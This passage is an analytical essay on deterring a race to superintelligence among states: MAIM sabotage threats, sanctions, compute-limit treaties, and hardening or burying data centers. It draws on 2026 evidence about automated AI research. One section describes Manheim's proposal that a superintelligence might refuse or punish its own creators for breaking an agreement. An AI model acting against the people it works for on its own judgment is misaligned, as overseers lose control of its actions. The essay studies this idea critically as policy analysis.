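Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states will have to work to maintain the standoff. They want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each remained exposed to the other's retaliation.

They also want governments to announce the escalation ladder in advance. If both sides understand that a cyberattack on a data center is a response to a particular AI project, the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. The racing state would also know what will follow if it continues. Announcing the ladder works best for open attacks. A government can declare that it is willing to sabotage training runs, but when a run later fails and nobody admits responsibility, the racing state can't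 tell whether its rival sabotaged the run or its own engineers made a mistake.

Putting data centers far from cities follows the Cold War practice of keeping missile silos away from large populations. An attack would then kill fewer people, which makes the threat of one more believable. A state that wants to protect its project therefore has an incentive to build near cities. Remote sites suit governments that already accept mutual vulnerability, but a government determined to race would see little benefit in them.

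Transparency is meant to prevent attacks on data centers that only run ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to check for hidden military deployments. For data centers they suggest AI inspectors, an idea they acknowledge is speculative. These inspectors would examine code on site and might report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model, whereas human inspectors might leak trade or military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention off-switches that would let several states shut a project down together.

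Deterrence depends on leaders weighing consequences, so Hendrycks and colleagues add that states should stop smugglers from supplying large numbers of AI chips to extremist groups and rogue regimes.

MAIM's proponents do not want the standoff to last for decades. Once AI has made countries richer and relations have improved, they imagine several states jointly supervising a slow intelligence recursion, with agreed shares of the benefits and a very low tolerance for risk. Their benchmark for acceptable risk comes from the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. MAIM is meant to allow time for such an arrangement. Some critics say that in the meantime it would put both sides on a hair trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence creates this danger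 and that their measures would reduce it.

### Whether MAIM needs retaliation and attribution

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons will survive to strike back, and the attacker can't stop them. The weapons don't launch without a human decision, and both sides understand all of this beforehand. AI projects, by contrast, advance gradually and may be partly hidden. Attacks involving AI may be hard to trace, and nobody knows how well sabotage would work.

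Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is finished. The deterring state doesn't need weapons that can survive an attack by a superintelligence, because it acts before the superintelligence exists. The racing state also doesn't need to know who would disable its project, since the prospect of failure is a reason not to start.

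The reply's point about retaliation is correct but incomplete. Wildeford and Delaney's point about attribution also applies only partly, because they discuss attacks by AI systems, while MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects. Missile strikes on data centers would usually be easy to trace. Some of the confusion comes from the original paper, which says that any state pursuing a strategic monopoly will face "a retaliatory response".

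But several of the missing conditions have nothing to do with retaliation. The deterring state still has to recognize that its rival has crossed a line, and its attack still has to work. Wildeford and Delaney note that the racing state could rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training elsewhere. Reliability matters more for denial than for nuclear retaliation. An even chance of losing every major city would deter almost any government, but the same chance of losing an AI project is less of a deterrent because the project could still succeed. Because Hendrycks and Khoja give up retaliation, MAIM depends more heavily on sabotage being almost certain to work.

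The racing state can also threaten to answer sabotage with force. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 U.S. Nuclear Posture Review, which by their account left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The comment defending MAIM accepts that a threat of all-out retaliation could protect a project, and calls it plausible but destabilizing. The racing state's retaliation could therefore defeat MAIM, even though MAIM can work without any retaliation by the deterring state.

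The reply on attribution is good for deterrence before a project begins but weaker once sabotage has started. Hendrycks and Khoja want early attacks to signal that the racing state has gone too far, but sabotage that looks like a technical fault signals nothing. If the racing state suspects sabotage but can't tell who did it, it doesn't know whose demands to meet or who could promise to stop, so Schelling's condition of assurance is not met. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project and perhaps discourage its leaders, but a state that wants to bargain will eventually have to admit to the sabotage.

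### Intelligence recursion as the trigger

A threat to sabotage all AI research would cover a large part of a modern economy, so the deterring state has to say which research it will not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja reject artificial general intelligence (AGI) as too vague a threshold. They prefer intelligence recursion, which covers fully autonomous AI research but not research in which AI assists people. They think recursion is the most plausible way for one state to gain dominance, and that the risk of losing control gives even allies a reason to object.

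A recursion would be so alarming because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one state is six months ahead of its rival and both advance at the same speed. If the leader then doubles its speed for a year and the rival doesn't, the lead grows to 18 months, measured at the rival's pace. If the leader speeds up tenfold, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' example, the lead grows to nine and a half years.

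Wildeford and Delaney object that there may be no clear moment to act, which they call a "salami slicing" problem. Like Schelling's child wading into the water, a state could automate its research in steps that each look too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a fleet of AIs independently engineering its successors would clearly warrant disruption, and that deterrence doesn't require an exact boundary. They write that American generals have indicated that the United States would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. No one has specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on words such as "reasonable" without losing their force. States could start with a vague limit and clarify it through regular talks.

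Vague limits can deter, but the power grid is an easy case for them. A national blackout would be obvious within minutes, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. With a recursion, the deterring state may not know whether the forbidden event has occurred. The absence of an attack on the grid is also weak evidence of deterrence, since rivals may have had little to gain from one in peacetime. In law, a judge eventually decides what was reasonable, and later cases follow the decision. Two rival governments have no such judge and would have to settle what a limit means between themselves, possibly during a crisis.

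If an ambiguous threat of nuclear retaliation deters rivals from attacking the American grid, it might also deter them from attacking American data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore can't rely on that threat to deter cyberattacks without making China's threat of cyber sabotage less believable.

David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, warned that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time at months to years. If a recursion proved faster, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier limit with a wider safety margin. That would give more warning but forbid more of the work that AI companies already do.

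### How close AI research is to the trigger

By late 2026 AI systems did a substantial share of AI research, though people still directed it. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents finished research tasks inside the company without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The estimated success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the increase may not be purely a gain in ability.

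These figures are well short of full autonomy, and OpenAI itself described humans as "still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But in a survey described by EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher would hypothetically have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the AI agents.

AI is progressing fastest on work with checkable answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had earlier found that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models' judgment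 lagged behind. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, 2026). AIs that recursively improve AI would need this kind of judgment to choose which research to pursue.

No known project has crossed the line as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, but part of the effect they fear has appeared. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to internal data at the developer of the Claude models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

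If the leader doubles its pace and the rival doesn't speed up, the six-month lead in the earlier example triples within a year. This makes salami slicing a practical problem. A deterring state that waits for full autonomy may find that partial automation has already widened the gap. If it acts on partial automation, it threatens the normal work of every leading AI company, probably including those in its own country.

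Automating all AI research would not necessarily lead to superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the Anthropic assessment as strong evidence that full automation is coming sooner than he had thought, but as only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a shortage could slow progress later even though it hasn't yet. A state that attacked when AI research became fully automated might therefore risk war to prevent a leap to superintelligence that would not have happened anyway.

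Rivals would also have trouble measuring how close a project is to the line. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can handle were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. An intelligence agency that trusted the benchmarks could therefore raise the alarm much too early. Mowshowitz argues that the recent acceleration is clear only when one includes unreleased models, so an agency that looked only at released ones could raise the alarm too late.

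Access to a company's records would help, but it might not settle the question. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If a threshold a company wrote for itself takes this much interpretation, two rival governments could easily disagree about one they had left vague on purpose.

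OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up the development of its successors. Such figures would give rival governments a common starting point for the talks Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. A government that suspected a secret project would still want a way to check the figures.

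## The case for threatening wider costs, or for acting earlier

In the critique MIRI published in April 2025, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project, and that delay is a weak threat against a state racing for world dominance. A deterring state that waits until superintelligence is close would therefore have to threaten things other than the project, and Abecassis considers such threats much more dangerous. He would rather states act earlier, before any of them has the computing capacity to try to build superintelligence.

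### Why a delay may not deter

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: a state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, rivals must be able to monitor it, and the deterring state must be able to communicate it clearly. Two concern credibility, since the racing state must believe its rival has both the means and the will to respond. The last two are that the threatened cost outweighs the expected gain, and that the racing state's leaders respond to costs and benefits at all.

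He doubts that saboteurs have the means to stop a project. An attack designed to wreck hardware would have to spread through equipment of different makes, run by different organizations, and operators could halt it simply by turning off the power. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Hitting enough targets with missiles would also be difficult, and firing them takes far more political will.

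*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even a thorough attack probably couldn't stop AI progress permanently, though it could hold back the most advanced systems for a while, which might leave time to make AI safer. Progress depends partly on better algorithms and chips, which don't come from any particular data center. As they improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with smaller facilities that are harder to find.

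If the only threat is a delay, the racing state's expected gain is likely to outweigh it. Abecassis concludes that to deter that state, a threat would have to extend to assets unrelated to AI, or even to general hostilities. His argument is strongest when the racing state has a long lead, since in a close race even a short delay could deprive the leader of its monopoly.

### What punishment can do that sabotage can't

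Few writers on AI defend punishment as the main threat. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve attacks on unrelated assets for dire circumstances. Delaney mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars only in an endnote, as indirect ways of applying pressure. The most detailed proposals for sanctions come from researchers who want an international agreement to halt superintelligence, and who see sanctions mainly as something to try before using force.

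There is still a reasonable case for threatening wider costs. Punishment doesn't have to reach the project, so hardening the project doesn't weaken the threat. Moving a data center underground protects it from missiles but doesn't protect a car maker from losing its largest foreign market. A deterring state could also impose these costs in response to a project that it knew existed but couldn't find.

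Sanctions are also easy to adjust. A government can start by refusing visas, then freeze assets, and later restrict trade. It can lift these measures quickly if the racing state complies, whereas a destroyed data center takes a long time to replace. Quick relief helps with assurance, because the racing state can see the harm end when it stops the forbidden work.

Many more countries could take part, because any large trading partner could restrict trade. In a post about countries that stay outside a halt, MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on the United States, China or both for trade and technology. Together, those two could probably put great pressure on a smaller country, but each would find it much harder to pressure the other.

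Economic punishment also requires that the two economies depend on each other. An essay on economic deterrence in general from the IEA, a British free-market think tank, argues that a state can't hurt an aggressor by cutting ties that don't exist. American and Chinese efforts to become less dependent on each other therefore weaken this threat on both sides, as do existing export controls.

### Who bears the cost, and when

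A trade cutoff between the United States and China would hurt both countries. Particular industries would bear the costs immediately and would complain, while the benefit would be protection from a danger that many voters might doubt. A state racing to develop AI could therefore reasonably expect its rival to lift the cutoff after a few months.

Some threatened penalties are more credible because imposing them benefits the state that makes the threat. MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from countries outside the halt, partly because companies there could skip safety rules and undercut companies inside it. The companies inside the halt would lobby to keep the ban. But the ban would cost a state racing to build superintelligence only some export revenue, which is little compared with the value of superintelligence.

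Leaders might accept even severe sanctions in exchange for superintelligence. Suppose sanctions cost a country 3% of its national income for five years, or 15% of one year's income in total. Leaders who expect superintelligence to raise income by 20% a year would expect to recover the loss in nine months. Leaders who expect a rival's victory to end their rule would consider that worse than any loss of trade. Abecassis's objection to delay therefore also applies to sanctions. Sanctions are more promising against a government that doubts superintelligence is near or would bring dominance, because a moderate penalty could then outweigh the expected gain.

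Pressure could also backfire. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that strategic desperation drove Japan into a disastrous war in 1941. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the AI race. A racing state that sees its rival's sanctions as an attempt to strangle it may conclude that it needs superintelligence even more.

When AI companies are privately owned, sanctions against a country may also barely affect the company that is racing. MIRI's post says that AI companies outside the halt would stand to make huge profits but "are not on the hook for the damage" that a misaligned superintelligence would do. Others would also bear much of the damage from sanctions. A trade cutoff might ruin farmers and furniture makers while the AI developer lost only a few foreign customers. Sabotage avoids this problem because the developer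 loses its own data center.

Sanctions would therefore have to work by getting the government to restrain its own companies. Exporters losing money would press it to do so. Abecassis suggests that the government might instead let AI companies continue, for fear that intervening would spoil its chance of winning. Freezing AI executives' assets or denying them visas would affect them more directly, but only if they keep money abroad or want to travel. Restraining companies would probably be easier for the government in China, whose AI industry Mueller describes as more centrally controlled than America's.

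Timing may be the hardest problem, because sanctions usually take months or years to do serious harm and may not last once the project succeeds. If a deterring state waited until AI research was fully automated, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, the project could finish before its backers felt much pressure.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a deterrent for the case where a forbidden AI project succeeds and sanctions fail. Governments and companies would agree publicly that anyone who gains by breaking AI rules should lose more than they gained, and that future AI systems should help enforce this. If a forbidden project then created a superintelligence trained on the record of that agreement, it would recognize its creators' treachery and might refuse to reward them or might punish them.

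This would deter a racing state only if it feared that its AI would put the agreement ahead of its orders. Such a state would try to build a system that followed its orders. Manheim accepts that this is possible, but replies that a system with no regard for commitments would be untrustworthy and therefore disastrous for its creators too. That is a good reason for caution, but it might not persuade a government confident in its engineers. Manheim doesn't think the agreement would be enough to ensure safety, but expects it to shift incentives at least marginally.

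### Moving the red line to chips and data centers

The other way to gain time is to act sooner. Abecassis thinks automated AI research is the latest point at which a red line could be drawn, because little would separate a permitted system that writes software on its own from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He suggests drawing the line at the advanced chip plants or large concentrations of compute that frontier AI requires. The threat would still be denial, but it would apply to the capacity to build such systems at all.

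A line drawn earlier in AI development would meet Abecassis's criteria better. Training a frontier model currently requires huge numbers of advanced chips, and rivals can watch a chip plant or a large data center more easily than they can judge how autonomous a company's research has become. They would also have more time to respond to a violation, so slow measures such as sanctions would be more likely to work. Abecassis acknowledges that an earlier line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

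*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and governments would look for existing ones using supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers.

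Nobody could gather more computing capacity outside monitored facilities than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Together, those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and worked half the time, the 16 chips would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small secret cluster would be of little use for large training runs.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing AI systems, but developers could not train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until superintelligence can be made safe, which they think could take decades. They accept that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. They also acknowledge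 costs to industry and financial markets, and some risk that authoritarian governments would misuse the monitoring.

Limits on computing would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. A sudden advance could make the limits inadequate even sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress.

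The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and protect whistleblowers. But a handful of people could work on a new approach to AI with ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that they would be hard to detect. The earlier red line is easier to monitor at first, but keeping it effective eventually requires monitoring research, which is much harder.

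A state also gives up more by complying with an early limit. Under MAIM, a racing state can keep a profitable AI industry as long as it avoids the most dangerous methods. In the earlier example, a 65% chance of failure was enough to deter a state with such an industry to lose, compared with 95% for a state without one. A treaty that forbids most new training loses much of this advantage. But an early-stage project is far from superintelligence, and leaders may value such a distant prize less.

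Early denial would be fairly easy to impose on third countries. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one American and two South Korean companies supply most of the memory the chips need. A coalition that included these countries and China could refuse to sell to countries outside it, as MIRI's post proposes, and the chips those countries already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

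The United States and China already have large stocks of chips, and China is trying to build the whole supply chain itself. Neither country could therefore impose an early limit on the other just by withholding exports. To do so, it would have to attack chip plants and data centers that had so far served ordinary purposes, or persuade its rival to accept the same limits it accepts itself.

### Penalties for breaking an agreement

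A treaty would need its own penalties. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council could then order closer monitoring, demand that the member give up chips or call for sanctions. Given credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

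Except in emergencies, members of the draft treaty would try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before attacking, so punishment would come before denial. A state that attacked would have to declare publicly what it was targeting and on what conditions it would stop. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or retaliate for it. A state that left the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters, and it could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

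These rules provide much of the assurance that Schelling thought coercion needed, since a violator would know how to make the attack stop. They would be less useful if the violator were the United States or China, which would be the council's only members at first. Surprise inspections would need unanimous approval, so either state could presumably block one on its own territory. A state that had just broken the treaty might also ignore its promise not to retaliate. The final threat against a superpower would be much the same as in MAIM, though with a clearer red line and more warning.

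Members could also lose benefits. MIRI suggests offering them access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behavior, and a shared cluster fits because the coalition could cut off a cheater. Losing access would matter most to countries with few chips of their own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

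*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that leaders may be unwilling to commit to military action against violators, but adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules. That is plausible for a government that joined because it feared losing control of AI, but one that joined for cheap computing or to escape sanctions would not have that reason to risk a war.

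### Using punishment to protect AI projects

A racing state can also threaten punishment to deter rivals from attacking its projects. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States prepare such a threat. They interviewed experts from industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop in which 14 participants scored possible priorities. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI ranked among the ten most important priorities, but not among the ten most cost-effective.

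Gekker and colleagues say that the United States has never made clear how it would respond if a foreign state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. Private companies own most of these assets, so a rival might expect few consequences. They want the government to commit to responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. A detailed, mostly classified plan would help officials match the response to the attack, and a shorter public statement would leave some of this vague. They hope these measures would make attacks rarer and milder, but don't expect to prevent them all. They also warn that publicly naming AI assets as strategic targets could advertise their value and vulnerability.

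Sanctions are better suited to this purpose than to stopping a race to superintelligence. A state that steals model weights to save research costs might decide that the theft isn't worth the lost trade. The threat of sanctions is much weaker against the kind of attack that MAIM relies on, in which a state sabotages a project because it fears for its survival. Such a state could consider sanctions minor compared with that danger.

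A stronger threat might deter even that state. Delaney lists a credible American commitment to severe retaliation as an option for people who would rather see the United States race than accept MAIM. It would also suit people who strongly oppose China controlling a large share of the future. He puts the chance that MAIM slows American AI by at least six months at about 25%, by multiplying a 70% chance that China expects disempowerment, a 60% chance that it then attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. A promise of retaliation would lower the last two. If each fell to 40%, the overall chance would be about 11%.

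Mueller explains why threatening retaliation can be cheaper than building defenses. A government has to pay for defenses in advance, they may slow its own AI work, and an attacker can look for gaps in them. The United States already maintains armed forces designed to fight China, so it can threaten retaliation at little extra expense. Nuclear weapons make the threat especially strong against a large attack, because even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening.

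The threat of retaliation is harder to believe when the attack is small. Few people would expect a nuclear response to one corrupted training run. Drawing an exact red line could make a lesser response more credible, but Mueller notes that the rival would then also know how far it could safely go. A saboteur that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. Gekker and colleagues say that the United States can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack, but finds it harder to prove this in public. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. Retaliation is therefore most likely to deter the open and destructive attacks that MAIM relies on when quiet sabotage fails.

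The earlier model shows how much this could weaken a rival's threat. In that model, sabotage had a 90% chance of averting a harm of 200, the rival's expected harm from escalation could be anywhere from 0 to 200, and the project had an 81% chance of being attacked and defeated. If a promise of retaliation adds 100 to the rival's expected harm from escalation, the rival attacks only 40% of the time and the chance of defeat drops to 36%, although sabotage works as well as before. If everyone thinks the racing state is only 25% likely to keep its promise, the promise adds 25 and the chance of defeat is still about 70%.

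China could also promise to retaliate. If both countries did so convincingly, each would protect its own projects but lose much of its power to stop the other's. An American government that wanted to keep the option of sabotaging a Chinese superintelligence project would have to hope that China believed American threats of retaliation more than Americans believed China's.

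## Whether AI projects should be made harder to attack

A state that expects sabotage can also try to protect its AI projects well enough that an attack would fail. Three researchers at RAND, Michael Mazarr, Karl Mueller and David Frelinger, have proposed strategies that rely heavily on this kind of protection. In Snyder's terms this is also deterrence by denial, but here the racing state deters the saboteur by leading it to expect that an attack would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want states to agree to leave their AI projects exposed to attack.

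### Two plans built on resilience

Mazarr calls his plan Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. People would need time to test even a brilliant AI's discoveries, and factories would need time to build its inventions. There would then be no single moment when one state could dominate the rest, and so no last chance for its rivals to stop it. He worries more about a growing number of separate dangers that attacking a rival's data centers would do little to reduce, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own.

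The plan combines the promises of restraint described earlier with better intelligence about AI abroad and enough American investment to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr considers resilience the most important element. For AI projects, this means hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating their parts. For the rest of society, it means stronger cybersecurity, better disaster recovery and practice keeping essential services running when some systems fail.

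In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take inspiration from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterward. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race goes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States could do most of this alone, whereas Mazarr's plan also needs some restraint from China.

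Resilient Equilibrium depends heavily on the forecast of gradual progress. If an intelligence recursion could turn a six-month lead into one of several years, the owner of a well-protected project could complete the recursion without interference. Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed in such a leap might act rashly, even if they were wrong. His plan also offers less to a government that fears a rival will lose control of its AI. Stronger public services might limit the damage, but the government would have given up its means of stopping the rival's project.

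### Missile submarines and cities

Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each superpower had enough protected weapons, many of them on submarines, to destroy the other even after a surprise attack. This ability, called a secure second strike, made striking first pointless. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first, which has led to the criticism that it puts both on a hair trigger.

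Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize another part of the same history, the limits on missile defense in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. A superpower that could protect its cities might have been tempted to attack. Similarly, they fear that a state with a protected AI project could bid for dominance without worrying about sabotage.

Both accounts of the Cold War are correct, because nuclear deterrence depended on protected weapons and unprotected cities. The disagreement about AI arises because Mazarr compares a data center to a missile submarine, while Hendrycks and colleagues in effect compare it to a city.

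A state may want to destroy a rival's data center, as it might a rival's nuclear-armed submarine, before the rival can use it. A submarine that survives an attack only preserves the existing balance of power, and it can patrol for decades without becoming more dangerous, whereas an AI project that survives keeps improving and could eventually upset that balance. Even if two states protected their projects perfectly from sabotage, either could still lose the AI race.

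Mazarr wants states to keep a wide range of ways to retaliate, so that no one could expect to get away with an attack that superintelligence had made tempting. The United States and China can already retaliate with nuclear weapons, even if their data centers are destroyed. The comparison with a second strike is therefore a better argument for protecting armed forces and essential services than for protecting training runs. This would change if armed forces came to depend on large AI systems, because destroying the data centers might then weaken their ability to retaliate.

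The comparison with cities is also imperfect. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, writes that nuclear vulnerability came mostly from the laws of physics, which make missile defense difficult, and hardly at all from any wish to be held hostage. The ABM Treaty originally allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and neither country gave up a shield that could have stopped the other's whole arsenal. If hardening an AI project works well, states that agreed to forgo it would be giving up much more.

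Hendrycks and colleagues think that hardening a huge data center would be prohibitively expensive and unwise. They still want an agreement against it because even rumors of hardening could alarm a rival. This is a reasonable use for a treaty, but the proposal assumes the two governments worry only about each other. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defenses against missiles from smaller states. States with AI projects now have similar reasons to want protection.

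### What hardening signals, and what a treaty could limit

In March 2026, during a war with the United States, Iran attacked Gulf states that hosted American forces, and its drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a month later Iran's armed forces released a video that named another Emirati site, Stargate, as a target. Stargate is part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. By September the Emirates were revising their plans for the campus, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials were considering several smaller sites, some underground, with air defenses around them.

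The Emirates had an obvious reason to do this other than seeking world dominance. The episode weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a state that hardens its project reveals its intentions. Suppose that 10% of governments with large AI projects are racing for dominance, and that 90% of the racers harden their projects but only 20% of the others do. A government that hardens then has a one-in-three chance of being a racer. If attacks like Iran's raise the share of the others that harden to 60%, the chance falls to one in seven, and a rival that treated hardening as proof of racing would usually be wrong.

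A treaty would also be easier to enforce against some kinds of hardening than others. Satellites can photograph tunnels and missile batteries, as they could the large radars that missile defense required in the 1970s, but satellite images can't show whether a company has tightened access to its network or stored a copy of its model in another city. Companies need these measures anyway to guard against criminals and accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want much stronger protection for model weights, so that terrorists can't steal them.

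A practical agreement would therefore limit the burial of data centers and their air defenses while letting cybersecurity improve. That would preserve the threat of missile strikes but weaken the threat of covert sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues hope will make missile strikes unnecessary. Some security measures might stop criminals but not a superpower's intelligence service, which would leave the threat of sabotage partly intact. However, it is hard to see how governments could write that distinction into a treaty.

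Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that making American AI vulnerable enough to reassure a rival would be physically difficult, because the industry is large and duplicates many of its parts, and politically difficult, because it belongs to several private companies. This partly conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' view that AI projects are vulnerable by default. Both claims can be true if one giant training center is easy to disable but the industry as a whole is not.

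### Burying a data center

Hendrycks and colleagues write that above-ground data centers can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, so a state determined to protect its project might build underground. They estimate that building there could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years. Total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, leaving less for chips. Cooling the largest supercomputers underground would also be much harder than cooling a small installation. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, which a buried site still has to release at the surface.

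Hendrycks and colleagues give no source or example for their estimate of three to five times. The Emirati project cannot yet be used to test it because, as Stan notes, Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the project's cost or schedule. The original plan does provide a baseline for construction above ground. According to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, work on the first phase began in 2025 and the first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. If that part took a year and a half, the estimate would lengthen it to between four and a half and seven and a half years.

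The estimate of several hundred billion dollars looks plausible for a very large project. The first phase in Abu Dhabi, which includes a 1-gigawatt cluster, has a budget of $30 billion. At that rate, all 5 gigawatts would cost about $150 billion, excluding excavation. A smaller buried site would cost far less, so the estimate applies only to a state that wants its largest project underground.

Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. Hendrycks and colleagues say that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If that continued, a site that opened four years late would compete with projects with 16 times as much investment as when the site was planned. They add that expanding an underground site tenfold after construction would be prohibitively difficult. A state could dig more space than it needed at first, but it would pay for that space years before using it.

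Burying an AI project becomes easier over time if the aim is to reach a fixed level of ability rather than keep up with the leaders. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cited, work that now needs a 1-gigawatt site will need only about 12 megawatts in four years, even without better chips. A site of that size would be much easier to hide and cool. If a certain level of AI is dangerous however far ahead the leaders are, burial threatens MAIM more than the cost of the biggest projects suggests.

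Builders are already working on smaller installations. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026), a Russian trade report, describes two companies that plan to put AI computing underground for the American military, using a truck-mounted drilling platform. Emirati officials are considering mountain sites for their most sensitive data, including military data. These plans show demand for protected computing but don't show that anyone can bury a frontier training center quickly.

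### Spreading the work across distant sites

Dispersal protects a project by making an attacker hit more places. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) urge governments to prioritize dispersal and to treat data centers as critical infrastructure. The Emirati plan would keep most of the first phase where it is, with added protection, and probably spread the rest across the country.

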